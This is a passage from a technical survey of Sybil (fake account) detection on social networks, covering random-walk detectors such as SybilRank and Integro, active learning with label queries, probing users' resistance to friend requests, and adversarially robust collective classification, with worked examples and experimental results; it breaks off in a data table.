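This removes the assumption about the network as a whole, but the remaining assumption is still hard to meet. A community of 10,000 people with a mixing time of 20 would need far fewer than 500 links to everybody else, real or fake. Most groups of 10,000 people have many more outside friends than that. The algorithm did better in experiments than its theorem guarantees, handling attack links equal to 5% of the links among real accounts about as well as SybilLimit handled 1%.

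### Attack links in large numbers

Alvisi and colleagues used conductance to see how many attack links it takes to hide a cut. The conductance of a group is the number of links that leave it divided by its members' total number of link ends. The conductance of a network is the lowest conductance of any group with at most half of all link ends. Low conductance in a network means that some group is nearly cut off from the rest, so random walks take a long time to mix.

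One experiment used a Facebook sample of 63,392 accounts, with an estimated conductance of 0.020, and attached an exact copy of it as the fake accounts. With 8,119 attack links, the conductance fell to 0.005, leaving a thin cut that a detector could find. With 81,434, it returned to 0.020, so conductance no longer distinguished the attacked network from the original, although each fake account had only about 1.3 attack links on average. The fake accounts in Renren's largest group had about 155.

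Alvisi and colleagues also simulated an attack like the one on Renren, with isolated fakes that each had many attack links. All five methods they tried did worse than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. Their AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.49, with 0.45 for SybilLimit and 0.37 for the algorithm they recommend. They did not test SybilRank, but it also ranks accounts by short walks and divides by the number of links, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. Values below 0.5 are plausible because a walk can reach a fake with many friends scattered across the network more easily than a real user at the network's edge.

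They recommend simple checks that would force operators back to the kind of attack the proofs cover. One check is to flag any account whose friend requests are accepted less than half the time. Suppose real users accept 10% of fakes' requests. A fake that sends ten requests to real users then gets one attack link, and it has to send eight more requests to other fakes, which accept them all, to reach 9 acceptances out of 18. With eight links to fakes for each attack link, the fakes form the sort of cluster that SybilRank can find.

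The check loses most of its effectiveness at the acceptance rates researchers have observed. At the 26% rate seen on Renren, an operator can pass the check with two links to other fakes per attack link. In the Facebook experiment, people who had a friend in common with the fake accepted more than half of its requests, and an operator whose requests are accepted at that rate passes the check without any links among the fakes.

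Refusals may still be useful as evidence in the ranking itself. In *SybilFence* (2013), Cao and Yang concede that fakes can evade defences such as SybilRank, which Cao helped design, by collecting many links to real users. Their detector therefore adds users' negative feedback to the graph. Alvisi and colleagues report that Yu, in *Distributed Computing Column 43* (2011), had suggested two other responses. One was to protect only the well-connected core of the network, and the other was to give up worst-case guarantees and rely on weaker, less tidy assumptions.

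### Integro: less trust through likely victims

Boshmaf, who had led the Facebook experiment with automated accounts, also developed *Íntegro* (2015) with Logothetis and colleagues. They accept that fakes can befriend many real users, so they try to predict where the attack links are instead of assuming there are few. Their detector first trains a classifier to predict victims, meaning real users who are likely to accept a fake's request, from features such as how many friends a user has and how often they interact with them. It then gives a low weight to all links of predicted victims. The rest works like SybilRank, except that each account splits its trust in proportion to the weights of its links, and the last step divides an account's trust by the sum of those weights.

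Predicting victims is a clever choice because the operator of a fake account can make its profile look like anything but has little influence on how a victim behaves. Boshmaf (2016), in a longer version of the work, reports that Integro ranks accounts significantly better than SybilRank as long as the victim classifier is better than random. Tuenti tried Integro too.

The last step undoes part of the benefit, however. Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues (2017), in *Thank You For Being A Friend*, point out that low weights reduce the trust a fake receives but also reduce the number that Integro divides it by. Suppose every real account has one unit of trust per unit of link weight, and all attack links have a weight of 0.1 instead of 1. A fake with ten attack links and ten links to other fakes, which so far have no trust to pass on, gets these scores:

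| | Trust received | Divided by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SybilRank | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Integro | 1 | 11 | 0.09 |

Integro ranks this fake far down the list. If the fake drops its links to other fakes, SybilRank gives it a score of 10/10 and Integro gives it 1/1, the same scores each method gives the real accounts. Integro therefore helps a great deal against fakes that link to each other but hardly at all against those that don't.

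Koll and colleagues tested this on a Facebook graph with 4,039 accounts. Simulated users accepted 20% of requests from strangers, and up to 70% if they had friends in common with the sender, as in the Facebook experiment. Integro did well when clustered fakes sent fewer than 20 requests each at random. It became unreliable when only a quarter of the fakes' links were to each other and the fakes sent requests to friends of people who had already accepted. The researchers had no data to train a victim classifier, so they gave Integro predictions with the error rates its designers had reported. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a real classifier would have done better or worse on victims whom an operator had targeted through their friends.

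Of the three detectors in that study, VoteTrust performed best. It counts each refused friend request as a vote against the sender, and its AUC stayed above 0.8 in every attack. But to catch all the fake accounts in the targeted attack, it would also have flagged about 30% of the real accounts.

### Trust leaks

SybilRank's theorem assumes that attack links land at random, but an operator can gain far more trust by linking to a seed. In a network of a million accounts with ten links each and 100 seeds, each link of a seed carries a thousandth of all trust in the first round, while the average link carries a ten-millionth in each direction. An operator who gets one seed to accept a request therefore receives 500 times as much trust in that round as a randomly placed attack link brings in over all 20 rounds. Some of it flows back later, but a fake with many fake friends passes most of it on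 to them. The trust from that one link would be enough to give 10,000 link ends among the fakes the average amount, whereas the theorem allows for about 20.

Experiments show the same weakness in a milder form. When Viswanath and colleagues directed the fakes' links to accounts closest to the trusted one, the AUC on a network of Facebook users fell below 0.5, meaning the detectors tended to rank fakes above real accounts. Cao and colleagues placed 200 attack links near one of SybilRank's 50 seeds. SybilRank was the most stable of the six methods they compared, but it too got worse as the links moved closer to the seed. Keeping the seeds secret helps, and is easy because any real account can serve as one.

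Höner, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Minimizing Trust Leaks for Robust Sybil Detection* (2017), made the placement of attack links part of the theory. They refined the guarantees of SybilRank and Integro to rest on more realistic assumptions. They then included an adversary in the detection problem and derived its optimal strategy, which exploits trust leaks, the places where trust passes from real accounts to fakes. This strategy is a harder test than random links, but it is optimal only within their model, and a real operator might do more damage.

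Transductive Sybil ranking extends SybilRank and Integro. "Transductive" means that it learns from the same graph it ranks and does not need to generalise to a new one. Integro trains its classifier to recognise victims, and any reduction in leaked trust is a by-product, whereas transductive Sybil ranking minimises the leak directly. This objective better matches what the guarantee depends on, since a mistake about a victim next to a seed lets far more trust leak than one about a victim far from any seed. In experiments on artificial and real data, it did significantly better than competing detectors under a variety of attacks.

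Minimising the leak does not by itself solve the problem that Koll and colleagues found in Integro. If a ranking divides an account's trust by the total weight of its links, a fake whose only links are attack links can score as high as its real neighbours, however little trust reaches it. To tell such a fake from a real user, a detector needs evidence beyond the links, such as refused requests or a human check.

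## Proofs for learners that can check selected accounts

An operator who copies the real network can defeat any method that looks only at links. In the extreme case, which Alvisi and colleagues call a perfect attack, some accounts in an honest network turn fake without any change to the links. An operator can achieve almost the same effect by creating new accounts. Suppose a network has 1,000 real accounts, and the operator creates 1,000 fakes whose links to each other copy the links among the real accounts. The operator then places the attack links symmetrically, so that if real account 7 links to fake account 12, fake account 7 also links to real account 12. Swapping the two halves then leaves the graph unchanged.

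An algorithm that sees only this graph has to return the same list of suspects whichever half is fake. If the list is wrong about 300 of the 2,000 accounts when one half is fake, it is wrong about the other 1,700 when the other half is. The two error counts always add up to 2,000, so in at least one case the algorithm gets at least half of the accounts wrong, which is no better than guessing. This is true even if the two halves are easy to tell apart. Yu points out in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that an algorithm can find the cut between two such regions and still not know which is honest.

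One reliable label breaks this tie. SybilGuard uses the verifier's own account, and SybilRank uses seed accounts that staff have checked. But if the real accounts form ten separate communities, an operator can build an eleventh that looks just like them, and a known real account in one community is no evidence about the other ten. In simulations, *SybilBelief* (2013), a detector based on belief propagation, needed one label in each community. If a graph has no links, an algorithm has to check a large share of the accounts, because a label on one account is no evidence about any other.

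A platform can get more labels by checking accounts (label queries), but these checks are costly. In active learning, the algorithm chooses which accounts to check. The number of checks it needs depends on what the attacker can do and on how well connected the real accounts are.

### Frontiers and vertex expansion

In the model of Bressan and colleagues, the attacker's budget b limits only how many real accounts the fakes reach. The fakes may have any links among themselves, so they can form a perfect copy of the real network. The attacker may even add links between real accounts. Bressan and colleagues don't consider this realistic and include it only because their algorithm works regardless.

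The algorithm receives the graph, a permitted error γ and a permitted failure probability δ, but not b or the number of fakes. It can make label queries, which always return the true label. With probability at least 1 − δ, its list of suspects must misclassify at most a fraction γ of all accounts, counting both missed fakes and real users wrongly listed.

The frontier of a set of accounts consists of all accounts outside the set that have a link to a member. The vertex expansion of the set is the size of its frontier divided by the product of the number of accounts inside the set and the number outside. A low value means a few accounts connect a large group to the rest of the network.

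For example, take six real accounts, A to F, each linked to all the others, except that A is not linked to D, B is not linked to E, and C is not linked to F. Three fakes are linked to each other and to A. The frontier of the three fakes is A alone, so their vertex expansion is 1/(3 × 6), or 1/18. The frontier of B, C and D is A, E and F, so their vertex expansion is 3/(3 × 6), or 1/6. Any other three real accounts also have at least three accounts in their frontier, so the fakes are the group of three with the smallest frontier. If the operator creates 1,000 more fakes and links them all to A, there are 1,003 attack links, but the frontier of the fakes is still only A.

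For several earlier active-learning methods, the number of checks grows with the number of links between the two classes, or with another measure of the boundary that can be much larger than b. On Renren, the second-largest group of fakes averaged several attack links for each real account it reached, so these methods would have needed far more checks there than a method whose number of checks depends on b.

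### The theorem and the algorithm

Fakes stand out in this way only if no large group of real accounts has a similarly small frontier. Let F be the smallest frontier, within the real network, of any set that contains at least ηn accounts and leaves out at least ηn, where n is the number of accounts and η is about γ/log(1/γ). Leaving out constants, the theorem says that an algorithm with a reasonable running time (polynomial in n) succeeds if

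b ≤ γ⁶ · F / (log³(1/γ) · √log n)

and if it can make about

(1/γ) · (log(1/δ) + b · √log n)

label queries, times some power of log(1/γ). The algorithm works in rounds:

1. It queries random accounts to estimate how many fakes are left. If there are few enough, it stops.
2. It looks for a set S with a small frontier that is neither tiny nor nearly the whole graph.
3. It queries a few random members of S and a few random accounts outside S, to learn which side is mostly fake.
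4. It adds the mostly fake side to the list of suspects, removes it from the graph and starts the next round.

Step 2 is the hardest to compute. Finding the set with the lowest expansion is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works on every graph. Bressan and colleagues instead solve a relaxed version, in which an account may belong partly to S, partly to the other side and partly to the border between them. The solution assigns a distance to each pair of accounts, and the algorithm uses these distances to expand a starting cluster. At each stage it computes the smallest group of accounts whose removal would separate the cluster from the rest, and it keeps the best split found. An older algorithm by Feige and colleagues worked similarly but could return a set of any size, while the new one guarantees that neither side is too small.

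The theorem's condition then ensures that S does not split the real accounts into two large parts. Suppose it did. The real members of S would have at least F accounts in their frontier within the real network, and all of those accounts would also be in the frontier of S. But the frontier of S is not much larger than that of the fakes, which is at most b, and F is far larger than b. So nearly all real accounts must be on one side, and the other side is almost entirely fake. Querying a small random sample from each side is enough to tell which is which, even when the fakes copy the real network and the links alone cannot distinguish the two.

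These samples would need only a few queries, however large b is. The number of queries grows with b because the algorithm sometimes has to check a border account by account. Removing a set can shrink the frontiers among the remaining real accounts by as much as the size of the removed set's frontier, so the algorithm must only remove sets with small frontiers. S has a small frontier by construction, but the accounts outside S may not. If the accounts outside S turn out to be the fake side, the algorithm queries every account in the frontier of S and moves the real ones into S before removing the accounts still outside. The frontier of S can be larger than b by a factor that depends on γ and √log n, so doubling the number of reached accounts can double the number of checks.

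Each additional real account that the fakes reach adds about 46 queries, assuming a billion accounts, a permitted error of 10%, natural logarithms, and all omitted factors set to 1. The formula does not include the number of fakes.

Each round removes at least a fixed share of the remaining fakes, so the number of rounds is about log(1/γ). If every round removed half of them, four rounds would leave about 6%. Each round may also put some real accounts on the list, so the error allowed per round must be smaller than γ to keep the total within γ. This is why η, which sets how small a group the theorem considers, is smaller than γ.

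General theories of active learning would not give this result. They typically narrow down a collection of possible answers, which here is all sets of accounts with a frontier of at most b. Bressan and colleagues show that on some graphs the number of such sets grows exponentially with n, and the general theory then gives no better guarantee than checking every account.

### How few real accounts the fakes may reach

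The condition on b is very strict. With n at a billion accounts and an error γ of 10%, γ⁶ is one millionth. Dividing that by log³(1/γ), about 12.2, and by √log n, about 4.55, gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Even if F were all billion accounts, b could be only about 18.

F cannot be that large. It is the size of the smallest frontier among a class of sets, some of which leave out only ηn accounts, or about 43 million. The frontier of such a set has at most 43 million accounts, so F is at most 43 million. With F at 43 million, b is about 0.8, less than one account. For b to reach 1,000, the network would need more than a trillion accounts. On Renren, the largest group of fakes reached 6.5 million users.

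These figures only illustrate the scale and don't mark a sharp threshold. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, and its condition guarantees that the algorithm works when met but doesn't imply that it fails otherwise. Some of the loss comes from the method of proof. The factor √log n comes from approximating the best split, and Bressan and colleagues say they accepted a looser bound at one point to keep the presentation simple. Real networks are also unlikely to be as bad as the worst graph the proof must cover.

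The permitted error is harder to fix. If it is 10%, an algorithm may return an empty list whenever fewer than 10% of accounts are fake, and this one does so if its first sample contains few fakes. The banned accounts on Renren made up about 0.6% of all accounts, so an empty list would have met the requirement even with a permitted error of 1%. To be useful there, the algorithm would need a much smaller γ, but b shrinks very fast as γ does. Halving the permitted error from 10% to 5% makes the permitted b about 370 times smaller.

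The algorithm is also slow, because the relaxed problem in step 2 involves a number for every group of up to four accounts, and a network of only 1,000 accounts has more than 40 billion such groups. Bressan and colleagues prove that the algorithm works but do not test it on data.

Still, the theorem does not assume, as SybilLimit and SybilRank do, that random walks spread quickly through all the real accounts. It places no condition on groups smaller than ηn. In the example with a billion accounts, the members of a school or town could have almost no friends outside it without affecting the guarantee. But a community of 100 million people would violate the condition if only a few of its members were connected to the rest of the network, because its frontier would be as small as that of the fakes.

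### Checking how users respond to strangers

A platform can check how real users respond to fake accounts instead of checking whether accounts are fake. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) calls a user resistant if the user rejects all friend requests from fakes, and non-resistant if the user accepts them all. The platform can test a user's resistance by sending a few requests from its own dummy accounts.

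If a user is real and resistant, every account whose request that user accepted must also be real. A single probe can therefore show that many accounts are real, and the next probe can start from any of them. If that account is also resistant, everyone whose request it accepted must be real too. The inference runs only from the user who accepted a request to the account that sent it, because a resistant user may still have sent a request to a fake. Some users in Boshmaf and colleagues' Facebook experiment sent such requests. The platform therefore has to know who sent each request to whom, or at least who follows whom.

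Probing every user would flood the network with fake requests, so the platform has a budget of k probes. It also estimates how likely each user is to be resistant, for instance from the user's number of links. It aims to choose the k users whose probes will clear the most accounts.

This problem is hard even if the platform already knows that every user is resistant. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan show this with a reduction from maximum coverage, the problem of picking k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. They turn each set into a known real account and each element into an unknown account, with a link from the element to every set that contains it. Probing a set's account then clears exactly the elements of that set, so a good method for choosing probes would also be good for choosing sets. Feige had shown that no efficient algorithm for maximum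 coverage can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

Uncertainty about who is resistant makes the problem even harder. Even computing the average number of accounts that a given choice of probes will clear is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. But an algorithm can estimate the average by simulation.

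The obvious method is a greedy algorithm that always adds the probe that raises the expected number of cleared accounts the most. Greedy algorithms usually guarantee 63% of the optimum in problems with diminishing returns, where a probe is never worth more after other probes than before them. This problem lacks that property. Suppose user 1 is known to be real and has accepted a request from user 2, who has accepted one from user 3, who has accepted requests from 1,000 others. Each of the three is resistant with probability one half. If only user 1 has been probed, probing user 3 adds nothing, because the chain can't reach user 3 unless user 2 is probed too. Once the plan includes users 1 and 2, adding user 3 clears another 125 accounts on average, because all three are resistant with probability one eighth. A greedy algorithm can miss this plan because probing user 2 adds little until user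 3 is also probed.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan therefore propose a simpler method called traversing. It keeps a list of accounts known to be real. For each one, it multiplies the estimated probability that the user is resistant by the number of unknown accounts a probe would clear, and it probes the account with the highest product. If the user is resistant, the cleared accounts join the list. The method then repeats. It has no guarantee, but in a test on a Facebook graph it cleared more accounts than the greedy algorithms. With 30 probes, it took 119 milliseconds, compared with 52 minutes for the greedy algorithm with simulations.

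Finding users who are not resistant is also useful, because the requests they accepted may have come from fakes. To uncover as many of these potential attack links as possible, the platform can rank known real users by the number of links a probe is expected to uncover and probe the top k. These are the best k probes because no link counts for more than one user. On the Facebook graph, about 20% of the links found this way were attack links.

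### What the probes added to existing detectors

The tests used four networks, with between 4,039 and 10,000 real accounts. The fakes numbered about a tenth of the network and copied the links among a group of real users. They sent requests at random, with a preference for users with many links who had accepted fakes before, or to people near the real account they had copied. About a quarter of the real users accepted all requests from fakes. The platform started with known labels for 2% of the real accounts and an equal number of fakes. It could probe 1% of the real accounts to clear others, which was about 40 people on the Facebook graph.

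Three existing detectors then received the cleared accounts as additional known real ones. Across three kinds of attack and four networks, the AUC rose in 34 of 36 comparisons and stayed at 1.00 in the other two. When fakes on the Facebook graph preferred users who had many connections and had accepted requests before, the AUC of SybilSCAR rose from 0.876 to 0.954. On LastFM, a network of music listeners, the same attack left less to gain from probing, and the AUC of SybilSCAR rose only from 0.932 to 0.937. Using a second round of probes to find potential attack links and reduce their weight made little difference and sometimes made the results worse, which is to be expected if four in five of those links join two real people.

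In these tests, there could be up to one fake for every four real users, far more than the theorem of Bressan and colleagues allows, but the method doesn't guarantee how many fakes the detectors will find. The attacks were also milder than those on Renren. When the fakes sent random requests on the Facebook graph, they had about 3.5 attack links for every friendship among themselves, compared with 73 in Renren's largest group. SybilSCAR already had an AUC of 0.924 against this attack before any probing, so the results don't show that probing would make a failed detector work.

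### The cost of a check and the effect of a wrong answer

Label queries take staff time, but the number that Bressan and colleagues need hardly depends on the size of the network. Probes can run automatically, but they require the platform to deceive its own users, and a budget of 1% on a network of a billion people means sending dummy requests to ten million of them.

Probes can also be slow. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan based their figure for the share of non-resistant users partly on an experiment in which Arun Vishwanath sent students requests from fake Facebook profiles. Of the students, 18% accepted immediately and 30% declined, but 52% had not decided after two weeks. Users who have not answered may still accept, so a platform that counts them as refusals could overestimate resistance.

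Both methods assume that checks are accurate. Label queries in Bressan and colleagues' model are never wrong, but Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan note in their survey that it is usually hard to tell whether an account is real. Parts of the querying algorithm should cope with occasional mistakes. For example, if reviewers misjudge one account in ten, a sample from a side that is almost entirely fake still looks mostly fake. But if only 1% of accounts are fake, the same reviewers would label nearly 11% as fake, and the algorithm would keep searching for a large group that does not exist. Repeating the review removes random mistakes, but it doesn't help with a fake that convinces every reviewer.

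The chain of resistant users is more fragile because each conclusion depends on all the earlier ones. A user's resistance also depends on the account making the request. Mutual friends made a large difference in the Facebook experiment, so a user who turns down a dummy account with no friends may have accepted a fake with ten mutual friends. If 5% of the users who pass the probe have accepted a fake, there is about a 40% chance that a chain of ten includes at least one such user.

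An operator can make such a mistake spread. Once the chain reaches a fake, the platform may probe it like any other account it believes to be real. Renren's fakes accepted nearly every request, so a fake like those would seem non-resistant and end the chain. If a fake refuses the dummy's request, it seems resistant, and the algorithm then declares every account linked to it real, including the operator's other fakes. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan acknowledge that operators might program fakes to refuse requests for this reason, but their algorithms do not account for this. Known labels are open to similar manipulation. *SybilBelief* mentions that an attacker could take over an account known to be real, or get a fake onto the list of trusted accounts.

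A platform could avoid many of these probes because it has a record of how users answered requests from accounts that it later banned. It could also estimate an acceptance rate for each user instead of sorting users into two kinds, and combine evidence from many users so that no single user decides the outcome. SybilEdge, a detector for new fake accounts, computes rates for each recipient of friend requests, using earlier requests from accounts labelled real or fake. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) tested it on Facebook's global network after randomly flipping up to 30% of those labels. Its AUC was still above 0.80 for new users who had sent more than 20 requests.

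## Training against the worst change to profiles or links

SybilRank and similar detectors follow fixed rules and rank accounts by links alone. A learner that combines links with profiles has to decide how much weight to give each. It can choose the weights that minimize the damage from the worst manipulation an attacker could make within a budget. Researchers have developed this idea in detail for a collective classifier called the associative Markov network, first for attackers who edit profiles and later for attackers who change links.

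### Scoring a whole network at once

An associative Markov network gives a score to every possible way of labelling all the accounts together. Each account adds points for how well its profile fits its label, and each link adds a bonus if the accounts it joins have the same label:

score(y) = Σᵢ sᵢ(yᵢ) + Σ₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ b(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here y is a labelling, and sᵢ(yᵢ) is the sum of the learned weights that account i's features have for the label yᵢ. The second sum runs over all links, and b is a learned bonus if the linked accounts have the same label and zero otherwise. The bonus for two fakes may differ from the bonus for two real accounts, but neither may be negative. A link can therefore be evidence that two accounts have the same label, but never that their labels differ. Taskar, Chatalbashev and Koller call this pattern "guilt by association" in *Learning Associative Markov Networks* (2004).

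The prediction is the labelling with the highest score. A million accounts have 2 to the power of a million possible labellings, but with two labels a computer can still find the best one efficiently. The task is to split the network in two with the smallest loss of score, where separating two linked accounts loses their bonus.

Taskar and colleagues train the weights by maximising a margin. Let ŷ be the true labelling of the training network, and let the lead over another labelling y be score(ŷ) − score(y). The lead should be at least as large as the number of accounts that y gets wrong, so that labellings with many mistakes score far below the truth. Training then minimises

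½‖w‖² + C · max over y of [mistakes(y) − lead(y)]

where w is the list of all weights and C sets how heavily a shortfall counts. The first term keeps the weights small, since otherwise training could enlarge any lead by multiplying all weights by ten. The maximum is zero if every lead is large enough, because the true labelling has no mistakes and no lead over itself.

An attacker changes the lead by changing the data. If a stands for a manipulation within the budget, the learner now minimises

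½‖w‖² + C · max over y and a of [mistakes(y) − lead(y, a)]

Training against the worst change to profiles or links is a minimax problem, in which the learner chooses weights to minimise the most harm the attacker can do. The attacker knows these weights and responds to them, like the follower in a leader–follower game.

### A chain of four accounts

A small network can show how the two kinds of training differ. Four accounts form a chain, 1–2–3–4, in which accounts 1 and 2 are fake and accounts 3 and 4 are real. Account 1 has ten suspicious signs in its profile, and account 2 has only two. Account 3 has ten signs of a real person, but account 4, though real, has one suspicious sign. Each sign adds p points to the label it suggests, and each link adds w points if its two accounts have the same label.

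Labelling account 2 as real would lose the 2p points from its profile and the bonus for its link to account 1, but gain a bonus for its link to account 3. The true labelling therefore leads by 2p. Labelling account 4 as fake would gain p points and lose a bonus, so the true labelling leads by w − p. Both leads must be at least 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are p = 0.5 and w = 1.5. These weights also give a sufficient lead over every other labelling.

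Now the operator deletes the link between the two fakes. Account 2 no longer has a bonus to lose, so the lead falls from 2p to 2p − w, which is −0.5. The classifier labels account 2 as real although its profile hasn't changed.

If C is large enough for training to avoid any shortfall, training against this deletion requires both 2p − w ≥ 1 and w − p ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are p = 2 and w = 3. After the deletion, the true label of account 2 still leads by 4 − 3 = 1, and account 4 is still labeled real, also by a lead of 1. A link now counts as much as one and a half suspicious signs, down from three.

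The example depends on which links the attacker may delete. If the friendship between accounts 3 and 4 could also disappear, the only evidence about account 4 would be its suspicious sign, and no choice of weights would give the correct label any lead. Operators can't normally delete that link, so a learner that prepares for its deletion would give up accuracy without any benefit.

### Attackers who edit profiles

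The first method of this kind for collective classification came from Torkamani and Lowd (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*. Their attacker may change up to D features across the whole network, where each feature is either present or absent, such as a word on a web page. Trying every combination of changes and labels would take far too long, so they turn the problem into one that standard software can solve:

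1. They let features and labels take fractional values, so that an account may be 30% fake and a word half removed.
2. The score multiplies features by labels, which makes it nonlinear. They replace each such product with a new variable that may be no larger than either factor. For whole numbers, the largest permitted value equals the product.
3. For fixed weights, the attacker's problem is now a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear quantity under linear limits. Every linear program has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. The dual puts a price on each limit, including a price for each change in the budget.
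4. They replace the attacker's maximisation with its dual. The learner's minimisation and the dual then merge into a single minimisation over weights and prices.

The result is a convex quadratic program, so a solver can't get stuck in a false minimum. The number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of accounts and links. Most problems in the experiments took less than a minute to solve on one processor core.

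Fractional values give the attacker more options, so the relaxed problem can overstate the damage. Torkamani and Lowd's theorem shows that this does not happen with two labels, because the attacker always has a best attack in whole numbers. Torkamani (2013), in a project report also titled *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, gives the full proof. It shifts all the fractional values in a solution toward one label by the same small amount. The objective changes at a constant rate, so if a shift toward one label lowers it, a shift toward the other raises it. Each shift turns some fractions into whole numbers, and repeating it removes them all without helping the learner. The argument fails with three or more labels because there is no single opposite direction.

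The proof works when the attacker incurs a penalty for each change, but it does not quite cover a fixed budget. For example, suppose two linked fake accounts each have one suspicious feature worth 3 points, and the link adds 10 points if their labels are equal. If the attacker removes one feature, the true labelling still scores 3 points more than labelling both accounts real. That exceeds the margin of 2 required for two mistakes, so the loss is 0. Removing both features would reduce the lead to zero and make the loss 2. With a budget of one change, an attacker in the relaxed problem, which allows fractions, removes half of each feature and makes both accounts half real, causing a loss of 1. Shifting these fractions to whole numbers would either remove both features, which exceeds the budget, or remove neither, which lowers the loss to 0.

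The weights therefore aren't always optimal for a fixed budget, contrary to the theorem. The error is conservative, because the relaxed problem can only overestimate an attack's effect. It may also be rare in practice. On a collection of news articles with four classes, which the theorem doesn't cover, every solution was in whole numbers.

### Results with up to a quarter of features changed

Torkamani and Lowd compared four classifiers. The new method uses links and trains against an attacker. The plain associative network uses links but doesn't train against an attacker. The other two are support vector machines (SVMs), which classify each item separately and don't use links, and only one of them trains against an attacker. These three are special cases of the new method, with the attacker's budget, the link bonuses, or both set to zero.

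They used three kinds of data:

- Ten artificial networks had 100 nodes each. Half of the nodes had uninformative features, and on average seven of a node's eight neighbours shared its class, so a good classifier needed both features and links.
- A network of political blogs came from a 2004 collection of 1,490 liberal and conservative blogs. The features were 100 words from new copies of the blogs that the researchers downloaded in 2012.
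- Reuters news articles belonged to four topics, with 200 words as features. The researchers linked each article to the two others with the most similar wording.

The simulated attacker knew the weights of whichever model it was attacking and changed between 0 and 25% of the features. Finding the attack that causes the most errors is usually intractable, so the attacker solved the relaxed problem. The new method had the lowest error at almost every attack strength. With no attack, it did about as well as the plain network. Training against an attacker who changes 20% of the features raised its error on unaltered data by less than one percentage point on the artificial networks and the Reuters articles, and slightly lowered it on the blogs. The error on the blogs may have fallen because the words bloggers used changed between the training and test data, and weights that withstand an attacker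 may also withstand ordinary change.

The plain network did better than the attack-trained SVM against weak attacks but much worse against strong ones. On the blogs, its error rose sharply once attacks reached a certain strength, and exceeded even the ordinary SVM's in one or two of the eight test splits. By then the attacker had caused enough blogs to be misclassified that the links spread the mistakes to their neighbours. A platform that adds links to its classifier without preparing for manipulation may therefore get worse results than it would without them.

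Changing the same number of features at random had little effect on any of the four classifiers. Tests with random noise are therefore poor evidence that a classifier would withstand an attacker who knows its weights.

### Why robust training limits the largest weights

In the thesis *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Torkamani (2016) looked at the weights each method learned from the blogs. The plain network gave a few words very high weights, which an attacker could exploit by adding or removing just those words. Robust training capped the largest weights and spread the evidence over more words.

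This led to a simpler method, which Lowd (2016) explains in the talk *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*. Each labelling has a list of counts, such as how often a given word occurs in fake accounts and how many links join two fakes. The true labelling's lead over another is the sum of the differences between their counts, each multiplied by its weight. An attacker who can shift these differences by a total of B does the most damage by putting the whole shift on the count with the largest weight, which reduces the lead by B times that weight. Training against this attacker is the same as ordinary training with an extra penalty on the largest weight, so the learner doesn't need to simulate an attack.

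The method also covers link changes. Adding or deleting one link alters these differences by at most 2 in total, so setting B to twice the link budget is enough. But the method also guards against shifts that no real manipulation could cause, and it limits link bonuses and word weights equally, regardless of which is easier for the attacker to exploit. In Torkamani's experiments, a model trained this way on political blogs from 2004 could do substantially better than an ordinary one when tested on data from 2003 to 2013. Nobody was attacking the classifier, so this is evidence of robustness to gradual change.

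### Attackers who change links

Torkamani and Lowd's original method does not let the attacker add or remove links, and they expected that allowing this would almost certainly make the problem non-convex. Their proof shifts all fractional values toward one label. A suspicious word's value can shift with the others because the word counts toward "fake". But a link supports both accounts being fake and both being real equally, so its value has no consistent direction to move when the other fractions move toward "fake".

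In *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks*, Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) accept that they can't solve the problem exactly. Their attacker has one budget for deleting links and another for adding them. It may add links only between accounts with different true labels, which on a social platform are attack links, because a link between accounts with the same label would usually help the classifier.

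The method again allows fractional values and uses duality. Each existing link gets a variable that is 1 if the attacker keeps the link and 0 if the attacker deletes it. A link's bonus is now the product of this variable and the labels at the link's two ends. The method replaces that product with a new variable that cannot exceed any of the three factors. Taking the dual then gives the learner a convex quadratic program. This program minimises an upper bound on the damage, which may be higher than any real attacker could cause.

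To find out how much higher, Zhou and Vorobeychik turn fractional attacks into real ones by randomised rounding. Each round randomly draws a label, either "keep" or "delete", and a threshold between 0 and 1. Each account that has no label yet gets the drawn label if its fraction for that label reaches the threshold, and undecided links are kept or deleted by the same rule. The rounds continue until every account has a label and every link is decided. The probability that an account ends up with a given label equals its fraction for that label. With K labels, the expected total of link bonuses is at least 1/(K+4) of its value in the fractional attack, or one sixth with two labels.

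From this they derive a bound on the learner's objective. For an attacker who only deletes links, the minimum of the relaxed problem exceeds the true minimum by at most

(K+3)/(K+4) · C · |E| · ε

where |E| is the number of links and ε is the largest link bonus in the truly optimal weights. The proof has a weak step, because rounding can delete more links than the budget allows. Zhou and Vorobeychik also describe a version that deletes exactly the permitted number, but when they show that it does at least as much damage as the first, they overlook that the first may have overspent.

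With two labels, a simpler argument avoids this problem and usually gives a better bound. If the attacker in the relaxed problem puts back all deleted links, the damage falls by at most ε per link, or D⁻ · ε in total, where D⁻ is the deletion budget. The remaining problem is the ordinary one of choosing labels, which has a solution in whole numbers. The gap is therefore at most C · D⁻ · ε. If the attacker may delete a tenth of the links, the bound is 0.1 · C · |E| · ε, compared with 0.83 · C · |E| · ε from the rounding argument.

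Neither bound shows that robust training is worth doing, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments. Ordinary training ignores the attacker, but its result is also within C · D⁻ · ε of the best possible, where ε is now the largest link bonus in the ordinary weights. This holds because deleting D⁻ links can lower any lead by at most D⁻ · ε.

### Experiments with changed links

Zhou and Vorobeychik turned four standard collections of documents into two-class problems:

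| Data | Documents | Links | Meaning of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 862 | 1,860 | similar wording |
| WebKB | 877 | 2,282 | similar wording |
| Cora | 852 | 838 | citation |
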